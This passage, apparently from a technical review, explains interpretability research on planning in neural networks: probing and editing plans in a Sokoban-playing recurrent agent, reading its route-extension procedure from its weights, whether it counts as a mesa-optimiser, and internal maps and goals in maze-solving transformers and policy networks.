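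The overlapping routes may be a by-product of the readout. When the model could still produce either of two videos, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blend of both, with each route at half strength. Wang and colleagues argue that the candidates are too coherent to be ordinary blur, and that they are more common after the extra training. But a blend of two sensible routes would also look coherent, whether or not the model compares them.

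They also replaced the whole video with pure noise at a single denoising step, which cut the average score from 0.685 to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step did much less damage. They take this as evidence that the reasoning happens across denoising steps, but the comparison is uneven. The model can use the other frames to repair a single noisy one, but noise in every frame erases all the progress so far.

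To test whether the model compares the routes, a researcher could wait until both are visible, then edit the maze image that guides the model, adding an obstacle far along the stronger route. If later steps evaluate where each route leads, the model should switch to the other route. If they only sharpen the route that was already stronger, the robot should walk into the obstacle.

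## Decoding and changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues replaced the route a Sokoban agent was forming with one they had chosen, then checked whether the agent followed it. None of the studies of visible routes did this. Their agent was a three-layer DRC playing on an eight-by-eight board. They trained it on 900,000 levels for 250 million moves, using only the game's rewards, and it then solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

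The agent receives the eight-by-eight board as seven numbers per square, which mark whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target and so on. Each layer's hidden state has the same layout, with 32 numbers per square. Bush and colleagues reasoned that if the agent plans, the numbers at each square might record what will happen there.

### Two facts about every square

They tried to decode two facts. One is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the agent stands to the left of a box and is about to push it two squares to the right, onto a target:

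```
square                      1       2       3       4
contents                    agent   box     floor   target
agent next enters from      never   left    left    never
box next pushed             never   right   right   never
```

After the first push, both values for square 2 change to "never", because the agent has nothing more to do there. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each level ended.

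A 1-by-1 probe predicts a square's value from the 32 numbers at that square alone. A 3-by-3 probe also uses the numbers at the eight surrounding squares. Baseline probes of both sizes receive the raw board instead of the hidden state.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the agent never visits most squares again and a probe could do well by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 combines them, and macro F1 is the plain average over the five values:

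```
F1 = 2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall)

1-by-1 baseline, agent's direction:
(0.90 never + 0.23 right + 0 up + 0 down + 0 left) / 5 = 0.23
```

The baseline is nearly perfect at finding the "never" squares but almost useless for directions, and macro F1 reflects this. Averaging the published scores in the same way gives:

| Probe | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
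| Agent's direction, 1 by 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's direction, 3 by 3 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box's direction, 1 by 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box's direction, 3 by 3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A linear probe can get far more information about the future from the hidden state than from the board. Reading nine squares instead of one doubles the probe's score on the board but adds little on the hidden state, so the agent seems to store each fact at the square it concerns. The board probe is a fairly weak baseline, though, because it reads at most a small patch of the board, whereas the numbers at one square of the hidden state can depend on all of it. The gap shows that the network has computed something about the future, but not what method it used.

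The agent could also have stored its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. To test this, the researchers trained probes on a layer's entire hidden state to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the 1-by-1 probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The decoded plan is therefore more like a map than a list of moves. It gives the next direction for each square but not the order in which the agent will push the boxes.

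### A route that grows from both ends

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows for a whole board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The researchers then drew the map after each recurrent step to see how these routes formed. The board below is a simplified one that combines features of several of their levels. A is the agent, B a box, T a target and # a wall:

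```
   the board         early plan       partial new plan     final plan

. . . . . .        . . . . . .        . . . . . .        . . . . . .
. . . . . .        . . . . . .        . . . > v .        . > > > v .
. . # # T .        . . # # T .        . ^ # # T .        . ^ # # T .
A B . . . #        A > > > ^ #        A ^ . . . #        A ^ . . . #
. . # # # #        . . # # # #        . . # # # #        . . # # # #
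```

The early plan is the shortest route for the box, three pushes to the right and one up. It can't work because the agent would have to stand below the box for the last push, where there is a wall. In one of the real levels, the decoded plan started with a similar route, through a corridor from which the agent could not have pushed the box up onto the target. Over the next few moves, a longer route to the same target replaced it.

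The third panel shows how a new route can form. Two arrows lead forward from the box and two lead back from the target, and the plan is complete once they meet. In another real level, a route grew forward from the bottom-right box until it joined one that had grown backward from the top-right target. Sometimes several routes grew during the same recurrent step, for example from two targets.

This is why Bush and colleagues compare the process to parallel bidirectional search. For a program that examines one position at a time, searching from both ends can greatly reduce the work. With four options per move and a solution six moves long, searching from one end means examining up to 4^6 = 4,096 sequences, while two searches of three moves each cover 2 × 4^3 = 128. A convolutional network extends all branches at once, so it saves only about half the rounds, as with the two floods in a maze.

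Halving the time would still be useful in Sokoban, where one early push can make the level unsolvable. The game also suits the method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. The usual planning agents, such as AlphaZero, search forward from the current position, and nothing in this agent's training specified a different approach.

The maps are less informative about whether the agent compares alternatives. A probe assigns each square only one of five values, so if the hidden state held two routes through the same square, the map would show only the stronger one. When one plan seems to replace another, the agent may have been comparing the two all along, or it may have been revising a single plan.

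### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting each level gave 200 of each type. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

The intervention adds the 32 weights that a 1-by-1 probe learned for one of the five values to the numbers at a chosen square:

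```
new state at square = old state + strength x probe's weights for the value
```

The researchers added "never" at the squares of the short route and the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. The success rates, in per cent, with random weights of similar size as the control, were:

| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
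|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control was necessary because, in most layers, random weights sent the agent the long way in about three cases in ten. The rate also varied widely between sets of random weights. Almost any large disturbance along the short route can probably divert the agent from it. The fairest single comparison for boxes is in layer 3, where the probe's weights worked in 80.6 per cent of levels and random weights in 4.1 per cent.

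The decoded plans changed too. The researchers had added a direction at only one square of the long route, but arrows then appeared along the rest of it. So the network built a new plan from the altered starting point and followed it, rather than happening to take the long route because the researchers had blocked the short one.

Leaving out the "never" part made the interventions less successful, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path mainly by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes by some other means. Very weak interventions had little effect, and very strong ones disrupted the agent.

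The agent's planned box directions were easiest to decode in layer 2, but changing them worked best in layer 3. The probes are also imprecise. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that they give weight to channels that only happen to correlate with the plan.

### Whether the agent evaluates its plans

The probes are good evidence that the agent forms plans, and the interventions are good evidence that these plans influence its actions. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans. The evidence for this is weaker because it consists largely of pictures of plans that improved.

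The researchers built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see. They don't report how often the agent replaces an unworkable route on ordinary levels, or how often it drops a good one. They write that the agent "appears to realize" that a route will fail, but the arrows show only that the route changed. A network that refines a rough first guess would also tend to replace bad routes with better ones.

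Part of their answer is that finding the faults requires looking at consequences. In one level, the early plan pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target elsewhere on the board. In another level, the early plan sent two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach no other target, and after three recurrent steps the plan for the other box changed. There would be no reason for this change if the arrows for each box formed independently.

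They also changed the walls while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed to use it in only three of five. They suggest that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops working on them. This looks more like a process that repairs blocked routes than one that keeps comparing the current route with alternatives.

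The best quantitative evidence comes from levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor and ruins the level. Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths and forced the agent to wait before moving:

| Corridor length in squares | Waiting steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
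|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each additional four squares of corridor required about one more waiting step, which gives the network three more recurrent steps. The decoded plans suggest why. In the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far box toward the mouth. When the path reached the mouth, the agent dropped its plan to push the near box onto the target and planned to push it aside instead. If the agent were following a rule of thumb about boxes near corridors, there is no obvious reason it would need more time when the corridor is longer.

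An intervention on similar levels tests the link directly. Without waiting, the agent solved none of 200 levels. The researchers then added a single arrow to the agent's plan at the corridor's mouth, marking that the agent would step there, as if the path planned from the far end had already reached that point. With this change, the agent solved levels it had failed before.

This worked very well in layer 2 but much less well in layer 3. Adding an arrow that pushed the near box aside worked well in layer 3, but did no better than random weights in layer 2. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or just after it, and updates the box routes in layer 3. The arrow in the first intervention might instead steer the agent's steps directly, without the network detecting a conflict. That would not easily explain its weaker effect in layer 3, where the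 same kind of arrow was most effective at changing the agent's path in the earlier experiment.

An arrow for a box represents a predicted effect of the agent's moves on the board, so the plan includes its own consequences. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* therefore calls the hidden state an "implicit" model of the environment, while conceding that it doesn't approximate the full dynamics of the game.

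The trap levels show that the agent can reject a tempting first move because of a distant consequence. It can therefore detect that a plan will fail or clash with another, which goes beyond forecasting where a box will go and seems enough to count as a modest form of evaluation. There is much less evidence that it compares two workable plans and picks the better one.

### When plans appear in training

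Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and trained new probes on each copy. The probes' scores rose mostly early in this period. Over the same period, the agent began to solve extra levels when it had five waiting steps, and this improvement was strongly correlated with the probes' scores. The rise in scores also shows that the arrows become readable through training, which makes up for the lack of an untrained network among the baselines.

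Many abilities improve early in training, so two of them improving together is weak evidence that one causes the other. For a more specific comparison, the researchers measured how much more accurate each copy's decoded plan became during the five waiting steps. Copies whose plans improved more also tended to gain more levels from waiting, as expected if better plans caused the gain.

### Other networks and another game

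The DRC's grid-shaped memory matches the Sokoban board square for square, which may make planning unusually easy for this agent to learn. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated parts of the analysis on other networks. One was a nine-layer DRC that runs only once per move, like an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2 per cent of new levels, and its plans also became more accurate during waiting steps. The researchers could decode both directions reliably only in its later layers and had to make the interventions four times as strong.

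They also trained a 24-block ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block adds its result to its input. It had no recurrence, so it had to form any plan from scratch in a single forward pass. Probes for box directions became more accurate until about layer 10, and those for the agent's own direction until about layer 16. The network may first compute where the boxes should go and then the agent's path.

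In four levels that Bush and colleagues examined, the box plan decoded from the ResNet grew from layer to layer, and in two of them it was correct by layer 10. Interventions worked best at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later ones. Bush and colleagues call the evidence for planning in the ResNet preliminary. If it holds up, a network doesn't need recurrence to build a plan in stages, because it can do so over successive layers.

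The researchers also trained a DRC on Mini Pacman, in which the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it, and special pills let it eat the ghosts for a while. The probe for the agent's next direction of entry, which had worked well in Sokoban, had little success. After some experimentation, the researchers had more success with a version limited to the next 16 moves. A 1-by-1 probe could then predict which squares the agent would visit, but predicting the direction as well required a 3-by-3 probe.

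The decoded paths tended to lead forward to a pill or an edible ghost, with no fixed length and none of the backward growth from targets seen in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues suspect that their 16-move limit is only a proxy for what the agent represents. They report no interventions in this game, so it is unknown whether the decoded paths influence what the agent does. The choice of what to decode also matters a great deal, because they would have concluded that the agent had no plan if they had stopped after the first probe.

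*Interpreting planning in model-free RL* describes an experiment on mazes that the researchers left out of the paper. They trained a DRC to solve mazes of between 5 by 5 and 25 by 25 squares, and a probe to decode which squares it would step on. The probe and all of the network except the final layers, which choose a move, work on a grid of any size. When the network ran for enough recurrent steps, the probe could decode routes through example mazes as large as 199 by 199. The agent could not have walked these routes, because the final layers accept only a fixed size of input.

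## Reading the Sokoban agent's planning procedure from its weights

Probes and interventions can show that a Sokoban agent has a plan and follows it, but not how the network produces the plan. That depends on the weights, which stay the same on every level. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the weights of one network. They later published it at the machine learning conference ICLR as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

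The network is the DRC from their 2024 study of pacing and waiting steps, not the one Bush and colleagues trained. It has about 1.29 million weights and was trained on ten-by-ten boards with walls around the edge.

### One grid for each direction

The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. The researchers inspected every channel while the agent played and labelled 59 of them **path channels**, because their activity describes future moves. In the simplest kind, high activity at a square means that the agent will push a box off that square in the channel's direction. Suppose the agent (A) is going to push a box (B) down twice and then right twice, onto the target (T):

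```
 the board      "down" channel     "right" channel

 . A . .          0 0 0 0             0 0 0 0
 . B . .          0 1 0 0             0 0 0 0
 . . . .          0 1 0 0             0 0 0 0
 . . . T          0 0 0 0             0 1 1 0
```

You can read the plan by starting at the box and moving in whichever direction is active at each square until you reach the target. In the real channels, though, activity varies in strength, some channels use negative numbers for planned moves, and many grids are shifted a square or two from the part of the board they describe. Each direction also has several channels. Twenty channels describe box movements, ten describe the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions.

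Some of this repetition is useful. Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and another will cross it later going down. If the "right" and "down" channels were both active there, nothing would show which push comes first. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Activity in the short-term "right" channel blocks the later push from the short-term "down" channel, so it stays in a long-term "down" channel. Once the agent has made the first push, the blocking ends and the second push enters the short-term channel.

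Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, 21 have no label, and eight turn the plan into an action. The box channels first pass their route to the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. Four of these last eight channels then pick out the next move at the agent's square, and the other four spread it across the board for the final layers to use.

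### How a route grows

The weights of a convolution form small grids called kernels, and the position of the large weights shows which way activity moves. For example, if the only large weight in a three-by-three kernel is on the left, each square copies its left neighbour, so activity moves one square to the right.

Routes start from the picture of the board. Some kernels respond to a box by activating squares ahead of it, and others respond to a target by activating squares that lead up to it. Kernels in the recurrent layers then extend these segments, some forward and some backward. Here is a simplified "right" channel for a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7:

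```
square              1   2   3   4   5   6   7
start               1   0   0   0   0   1   0
after one round     1   1   0   0   1   1   0
after two rounds    1   1   1   1   1   1   0
```

The two segments meet after two rounds. Bush and colleagues had inferred this two-ended growth from decoded plans, and its cause is visible in the kernels. Each layer has its own copy of the plan, so a route can grow several squares before each move. This growth is still much slower than path merging in transformers, where the reach can double at every layer.

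Turning kernels copy activity from one direction's channel to another's, such as from "down" to "right". Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so routes tend to continue straight and turn when something blocks them.

### Removing a route that hits a wall

On their own, the extension kernels would carry a route through walls and past its target. At those squares, signals from the picture and from channels that mark fixed features add negative activity, which cancels the extension.

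Negative activity can also remove the part of the route that led to the obstacle, because the same kernels spread it too. As a simplified example, suppose each square adds its right neighbour's activity to its own, and the result can't go below -1 or above 1. A route runs right across three squares and reaches a wall at the fourth, where the activity stays at -1:

```
start       1    1    1   -1
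round 1     1    1    0   -1
round 2     1    1   -1   -1
round 3     1    0   -1   -1
```

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, turned at one wall, and then ran into another. Negative activity spread back along this failed branch and weakened it at the junction. The other branch then became active there and eventually connected to the box.

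They call this backtracking. The second branch appears because the stronger branch competing with it has faded. A textbook search would instead return to a stored junction and try the next option, but this network has no list of junctions.

To test the explanation, the researchers made the activity at the second wall positive. The failed branch remained, and the planned route went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for cases where part of a route suddenly weakened after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the activity at that square positive prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. They suggest that negative activity in the short-term channels often has other sources, such as competition between directions. This is plausible, but the pruning explanation still lacks direct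 support in about half of the short-term cases.

### Leaving one route standing

When two routes take a box in different directions, the short-term channels compete. At each square, activity in one direction tends to strengthen itself and weaken the others. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by moving down then right, or right then down. Both routes appeared before the agent's first move. The "down" channel reinforced itself slightly more, and the right-first route soon disappeared. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

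In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find two plans represented at once, or any values that might decide between them, and concluded that their probes gave very little evidence of search. Reading individual channels later revealed competition between plans that the probes had not detected.

However, the agent sometimes changes its choice. In a level from the 2024 study with two equally good walking paths, it took three steps toward the right-hand path, then turned round and took the left-hand one.

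The competition appeared early in training. After about 19 million of the two billion training steps, the kernels were positive within a direction and negative between directions, as expected. Most of the benefit from extra computing time also emerged in this period.

### Clearing the memory and changing the plan

The researchers labelled the channels largely by looking at them, so the labels needed independent tests. In one test, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves by replacing the group's activity with what the network would compute from only the previous picture and an empty memory. The channels could still take part in short calculations but could not build up information over several moves.

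| Channels cleared | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

The random group makes the comparison fair, because clearing 59 channels would probably do more damage than clearing 37, whatever they contained. When the numbers were equal, clearing path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing the others. Most of the stored information needed for planning therefore seems to be in the path channels, although the other channels hold some too.

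In another test, the researchers edited channels to indicate a different move and checked whether the agent made it. They compared the results with edits based on the probes from their 2024 study:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
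| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, since the channels behind them feed almost directly into the action. Editing channels worked far better than editing along the probe's direction for the agent's movements, but only slightly better for boxes, where the margins of error overlap.

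The measure is also lenient, because an edit counts as successful if it can produce any of the alternative moves. In the 2024 study, the box probe scored 77.8 per cent on a measure of this kind but only 43.7 per cent on average across the alternatives, partly because the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box could then no longer reach a target. So the path channels strongly influence the next move, but something else in the network can override them.

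### Stronger weights for larger boards

The weights suggest why the network failed on zigzag corridors larger than 15 by 15 in the 2024 study. Activity fades as it passes from square to square, and training on small boards never required it to travel far. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a kernel passes on 80 per cent of the activity each time. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 or 1.4 has a large effect after 15 squares:

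```
original weights     0.80^15 = 0.04
weights x 1.2        0.96^15 = 0.54
weights x 1.4        1.12^15 = 5.5
```

The network limits how large its activity can become, so it could not actually reach the last figure. But a multiplier above 1 per square would amplify weak stray signals along with the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried this steering after replacing the final layers with a small readout that works on boards of any size. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The steered network also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level used to study backtracking. The original network could solve that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop.

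This is good evidence for the explanation, because a repair based on it worked. The network can carry out the procedure over much longer distances than it saw in training if the signal lasts. But the researchers scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state from earlier hidden states. Scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well, so the experiment doesn't show that the extension kernels alone caused the failure.

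### A partial transition model

The extension kernels contain part of a transition model, which represents how each action changes the environment. They encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the negative signals stop routes from passing through walls. When the agent moves, the new picture of the board also removes the completed step from the plan.

The DRC handles each box's route separately and doesn't seem to represent what the whole board would look like after several moves. A conventional search program would move a box in its internal copy of the board, update which squares were free and continue from there. Taufeeque and colleagues accordingly claim only "part of a learned transition model" in the abstract of the published version.

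Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, offer a much stricter standard. They call a world model faithful if its internal state preserves all the information about the environment's state, and if its predictions agree with what actually happens:

```
predict(encode(board), action) = encode(board after the action)
```

If the agent pushes a box out of a doorway, a faithful model would have to represent where the box is now and that other boxes can use the doorway. An extension kernel only continues the first box's route by one square, so it does not meet this standard.

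Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three systems built around explicit world models on simple control tasks. Some earned high rewards, but none solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully.

The agent's lack of a whole-board model still matters for explaining how it plans. In Bush and colleagues' trap levels, the agent had to avoid a push that would seal off another box. A program that updated a copy of the board would find the blockage when planning the second box's route. The network represents a separate route for each box, so it needs another way to detect the conflict, which the extension kernels alone do not provide.

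### Value without a measure of length

A planning program usually needs a value function, which estimates how good a state or plan is. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of activity in the path channels plays this role. Obstacles weaken this activity along a route, and when routes conflict, the direction with stronger activity prevails.

But no single number gives the value of a complete route. Strength can vary from square to square, and it settles as activity spreads in both directions. Strength also doesn't reflect the route's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training.

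The agent usually chooses short routes anyway, because a route grows about one square per layer and a short one normally connects the box to the target first. That route's activity then suppresses the alternatives before they are complete.

The researchers separated the effects of length and timing on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They started the network with both routes in its hidden state, each two squares short of completion. Both reached the target, but the straight extension kernels gave the longer one stronger activity on arrival, and the network kept it. When the researchers left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network kept the shorter one. A planner that compared the lengths of finished routes would have chosen the shorter one both times.

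This is only one hand-built level, but the kernels predict the result. The result may also explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes kept its old route after they had opened a shorter one, since a finished route has a large advantage over a new one, however short the new one is.

The network also has a value function in the usual reinforcement learning sense, a separate output that predicts future reward. This output does depend on length, probably because it counts the active squares in the path channels. The channels' averages over the board together predict it almost perfectly, which fits that explanation. But the count comes from a plan that already exists, and there is no evidence that the network uses it to choose between routes.

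### Has the network become a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". "Agentic" distinguishes the Sokoban network from earlier examples in which transformers appeared to solve small regression problems internally. As evidence, they cite the planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward. They consider the difference harmless because it is mainly that the value function ignores route length.

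Their group had already used the term in 2024, when the evidence was mostly behavioural. A reader commenting on *Pacing outside the box*, a post about that work, pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to search internally. The reader asked whether extra time might only let the agent process the picture in more complex ways.

This objection largely fails because the weights implement a procedure that extends several branches, weakens those that hit obstacles and keeps one that connects. Blocking the pruning or the competition between branches changes the plan as expected. This is a limited form of search, because the network can select branches according to where they lead.

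The claim is weaker on the other half of the definition, an explicitly represented objective. Some channels mark the targets, but the researchers have not found anything that scores a complete plan by how many boxes it delivers or how many steps it takes. The agent tends to take short routes because of how fast activity spreads, and to go straight because of the relative size of two kinds of kernel. These are properties of the procedure itself, and it is a stretch to call them an objective that the procedure uses.

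The network therefore counts as a mesa-optimiser only if "explicitly represented" can include the strength of activity along a route. On a stricter reading, it searches without a separate objective. The abstract of the published version describes a "planning-like algorithm" and does not mention mesa-optimisers. But in their slides for the same conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", while describing what they found as "sort of a value function".

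Taufeeque and colleagues hope that researchers will be able to find, audit and correct the goals of language-model agents that search internally. That would be easiest if a network stored its objective separately from its search. But in the Sokoban network, changing the balance between short and long routes would require changing how routes grow.

### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total. The paper calls them not very useful in one place, but elsewhere says they are sometimes important and apparently used on harder levels. Even the labelled channels fit their descriptions only loosely. When the researchers predicted each channel's activity from the current board and the agent's future moves, the average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for channels that combine directions, not much higher than the 0.40 for unlabelled ones.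 They regard these figures as lower bounds because the method could not capture rejected plans or gradual changes in strength.

The pattern of extension is clear when the researchers average many kernels together, but most of the individual kernels they display between "down" channels do not show it. They also simplified the analysis by largely ignoring the cell state, which is part of the network's memory. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move reduced performance by about 21 per cent, so it does contribute.

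The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

The main structures also appear in other training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labeled their channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and kernels that extended routes in both directions, and most showed the expected competition between directions. But all these networks have the same architecture and play the same game, so a transformer trained on Sokoban might learn a different procedure.

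## Maps, goals and partial solutions inside maze solvers

The Sokoban network's weights contain part of a model of its game and a procedure that extends and prunes routes. In several maze solvers, researchers have found information about the maze but not the procedure that uses it. A network's hidden state may record which cells connect, where the goal is or which cells belong on the route, but finding this information doesn't show how the network chose the route.

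Researchers often call such internal records world models, but the term has many meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and notes that a world model only needs to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The simplest world model for a maze is a map of the open connections. If every move succeeds, this map is also a transition model, because it shows where each move leads.

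### A whole maze in one hidden state

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict the next item in mazes written as text. Each text lists the open connections in random order, names the start and the goal, and then gives the shortest route one cell at a time.

A marker between the goal and the route signals the model to begin the route. The model has processed the whole maze by then, so the researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the marker, with a separate probe for each possible wall. In their best model, which had 9.6 million weights, the probes could reconstruct entire maps, most accurately at layer 2. The model had therefore gathered a scattered list of connections into one position before it produced any of the route.

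A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, had what the researchers call an adjacency head. This attention head attends mostly to cells one open connection away from the current cell. It would help the model take a legal step, but not choose between two legal branches.

The larger model reached the goal in 99.2 per cent of new six-by-six mazes, but only 84.0 per cent of its routes avoided crossing walls, so it reached the goal by an illegal route in at least 15 per cent of the mazes. It chose the first step correctly 86.7 per cent of the time. When given part of a route, it continued correctly about 99 per cent of the time before the final steps. Continuing along a corridor requires only local knowledge of the map, while the first step depends on where the goal is.

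This study's evidence is correlational. The map became easier to decode at about the point in training when the models became much better at new mazes, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not alter the map to see whether the route would change.

### Adding and removing connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) altered the internal maps of two six-layer transformers. The models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of loop-free mazes respectively, and differ mainly in how they represent an item's position in the text. Both receive the maze as a list of connections between cells, with a semicolon after each connection. Attention heads in the first layer copy the two connected cells into the semicolon's hidden state.

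The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find the numbers that stand for each connection. This second network learns to rebuild a hidden state from a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any one time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Terry had a single feature for each connection. Stan combined a feature specific to the connection with a general one for semicolons, which may be why earlier attempts to change such a model along one probe direction had failed.

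The researchers added a connection by raising its feature to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. In one example, they added a connection inside Terry that was not listed in the text, and Terry's route changed to match the altered maze. Across 200 examples for each connection, adding worked more often than removing.

Stan's results are weak evidence about this difference. Adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing one never worked, but the removal tests required longer lists of connections than those in Stan's training data, and Stan failed on those lists anyway. Terry could handle the longer lists, so its results are better evidence. Removal may be harder because the two cells still appear in the text, where later layers can read them again.

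These edits are good evidence that the models use their maps, but no evidence of search. Opening a connection inside the model is like redrawing the maze, and any solver that takes account of walls may then give a different route. Flood fill and a large stock of memorised patterns would both do this.

### A goal that can be moved

The network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* was trained to move a mouse to cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting the cheese. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the junction where the two routes part. It helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, which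 suggests that the network responds to how close the cheese looks rather than comparing routes.

About halfway through the network, the hidden state has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high activity at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the values in those 11 channels with the values from another maze. The mouse's preferred move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

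In one experiment, the researchers set a single position in one of the channels to a high value, changing one number out of 32,768. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for targets farther from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

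It is tempting to conclude that the network searches for a route to whatever location these channels mark. But the same edit would also redirect an agent that only takes the branch pointing toward the marked cell at each junction. In this maze, G is the original goal and X is a new one:

```
S . . # .
# # . # .
. . . . .
. # # # .
. X # G .
```

The agent turns right at the centre when the mark is at G and left when the mark is at X. It could be running a flood fill from the mark or following a simple rule of taking the branch that leads toward the mark, since both would produce these turns. To rule out the simple rule, researchers could place the mark so that the correct branch initially leads away from it at several junctions in a row, then check whether the agent still reaches it.

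The mouse network's goal is partly separate from whatever chooses its moves, but nobody has shown that the network searches. The Sokoban agent does perform a limited search, but researchers have not found a separate objective in it.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a recurrent transformer with about 27 million weights that solves mazes, Sudoku and other puzzles on a grid. It keeps two hidden states, a "low-level" one that it updates often and a "high-level" one that it updates less often:

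```
low  = L(low, high + puzzle)     two updates
high = H(high, low)              one update
```

HRM runs this cycle twice per segment, for up to 16 segments, and reads its answer from the high-level state. Training scores the complete answer after every segment without providing any solution steps. Nothing in the training requires the high-level state to hold a plan or the low-level state to work out the details, though their names suggest this.

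Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, examined the released model for 30-by-30 mazes. After the first segment, 24.7 per cent of its answers contained a valid route from start to goal. That share rose to 88.7 per cent after the second segment and then levelled off near 93 per cent, so most of the route forms very early.

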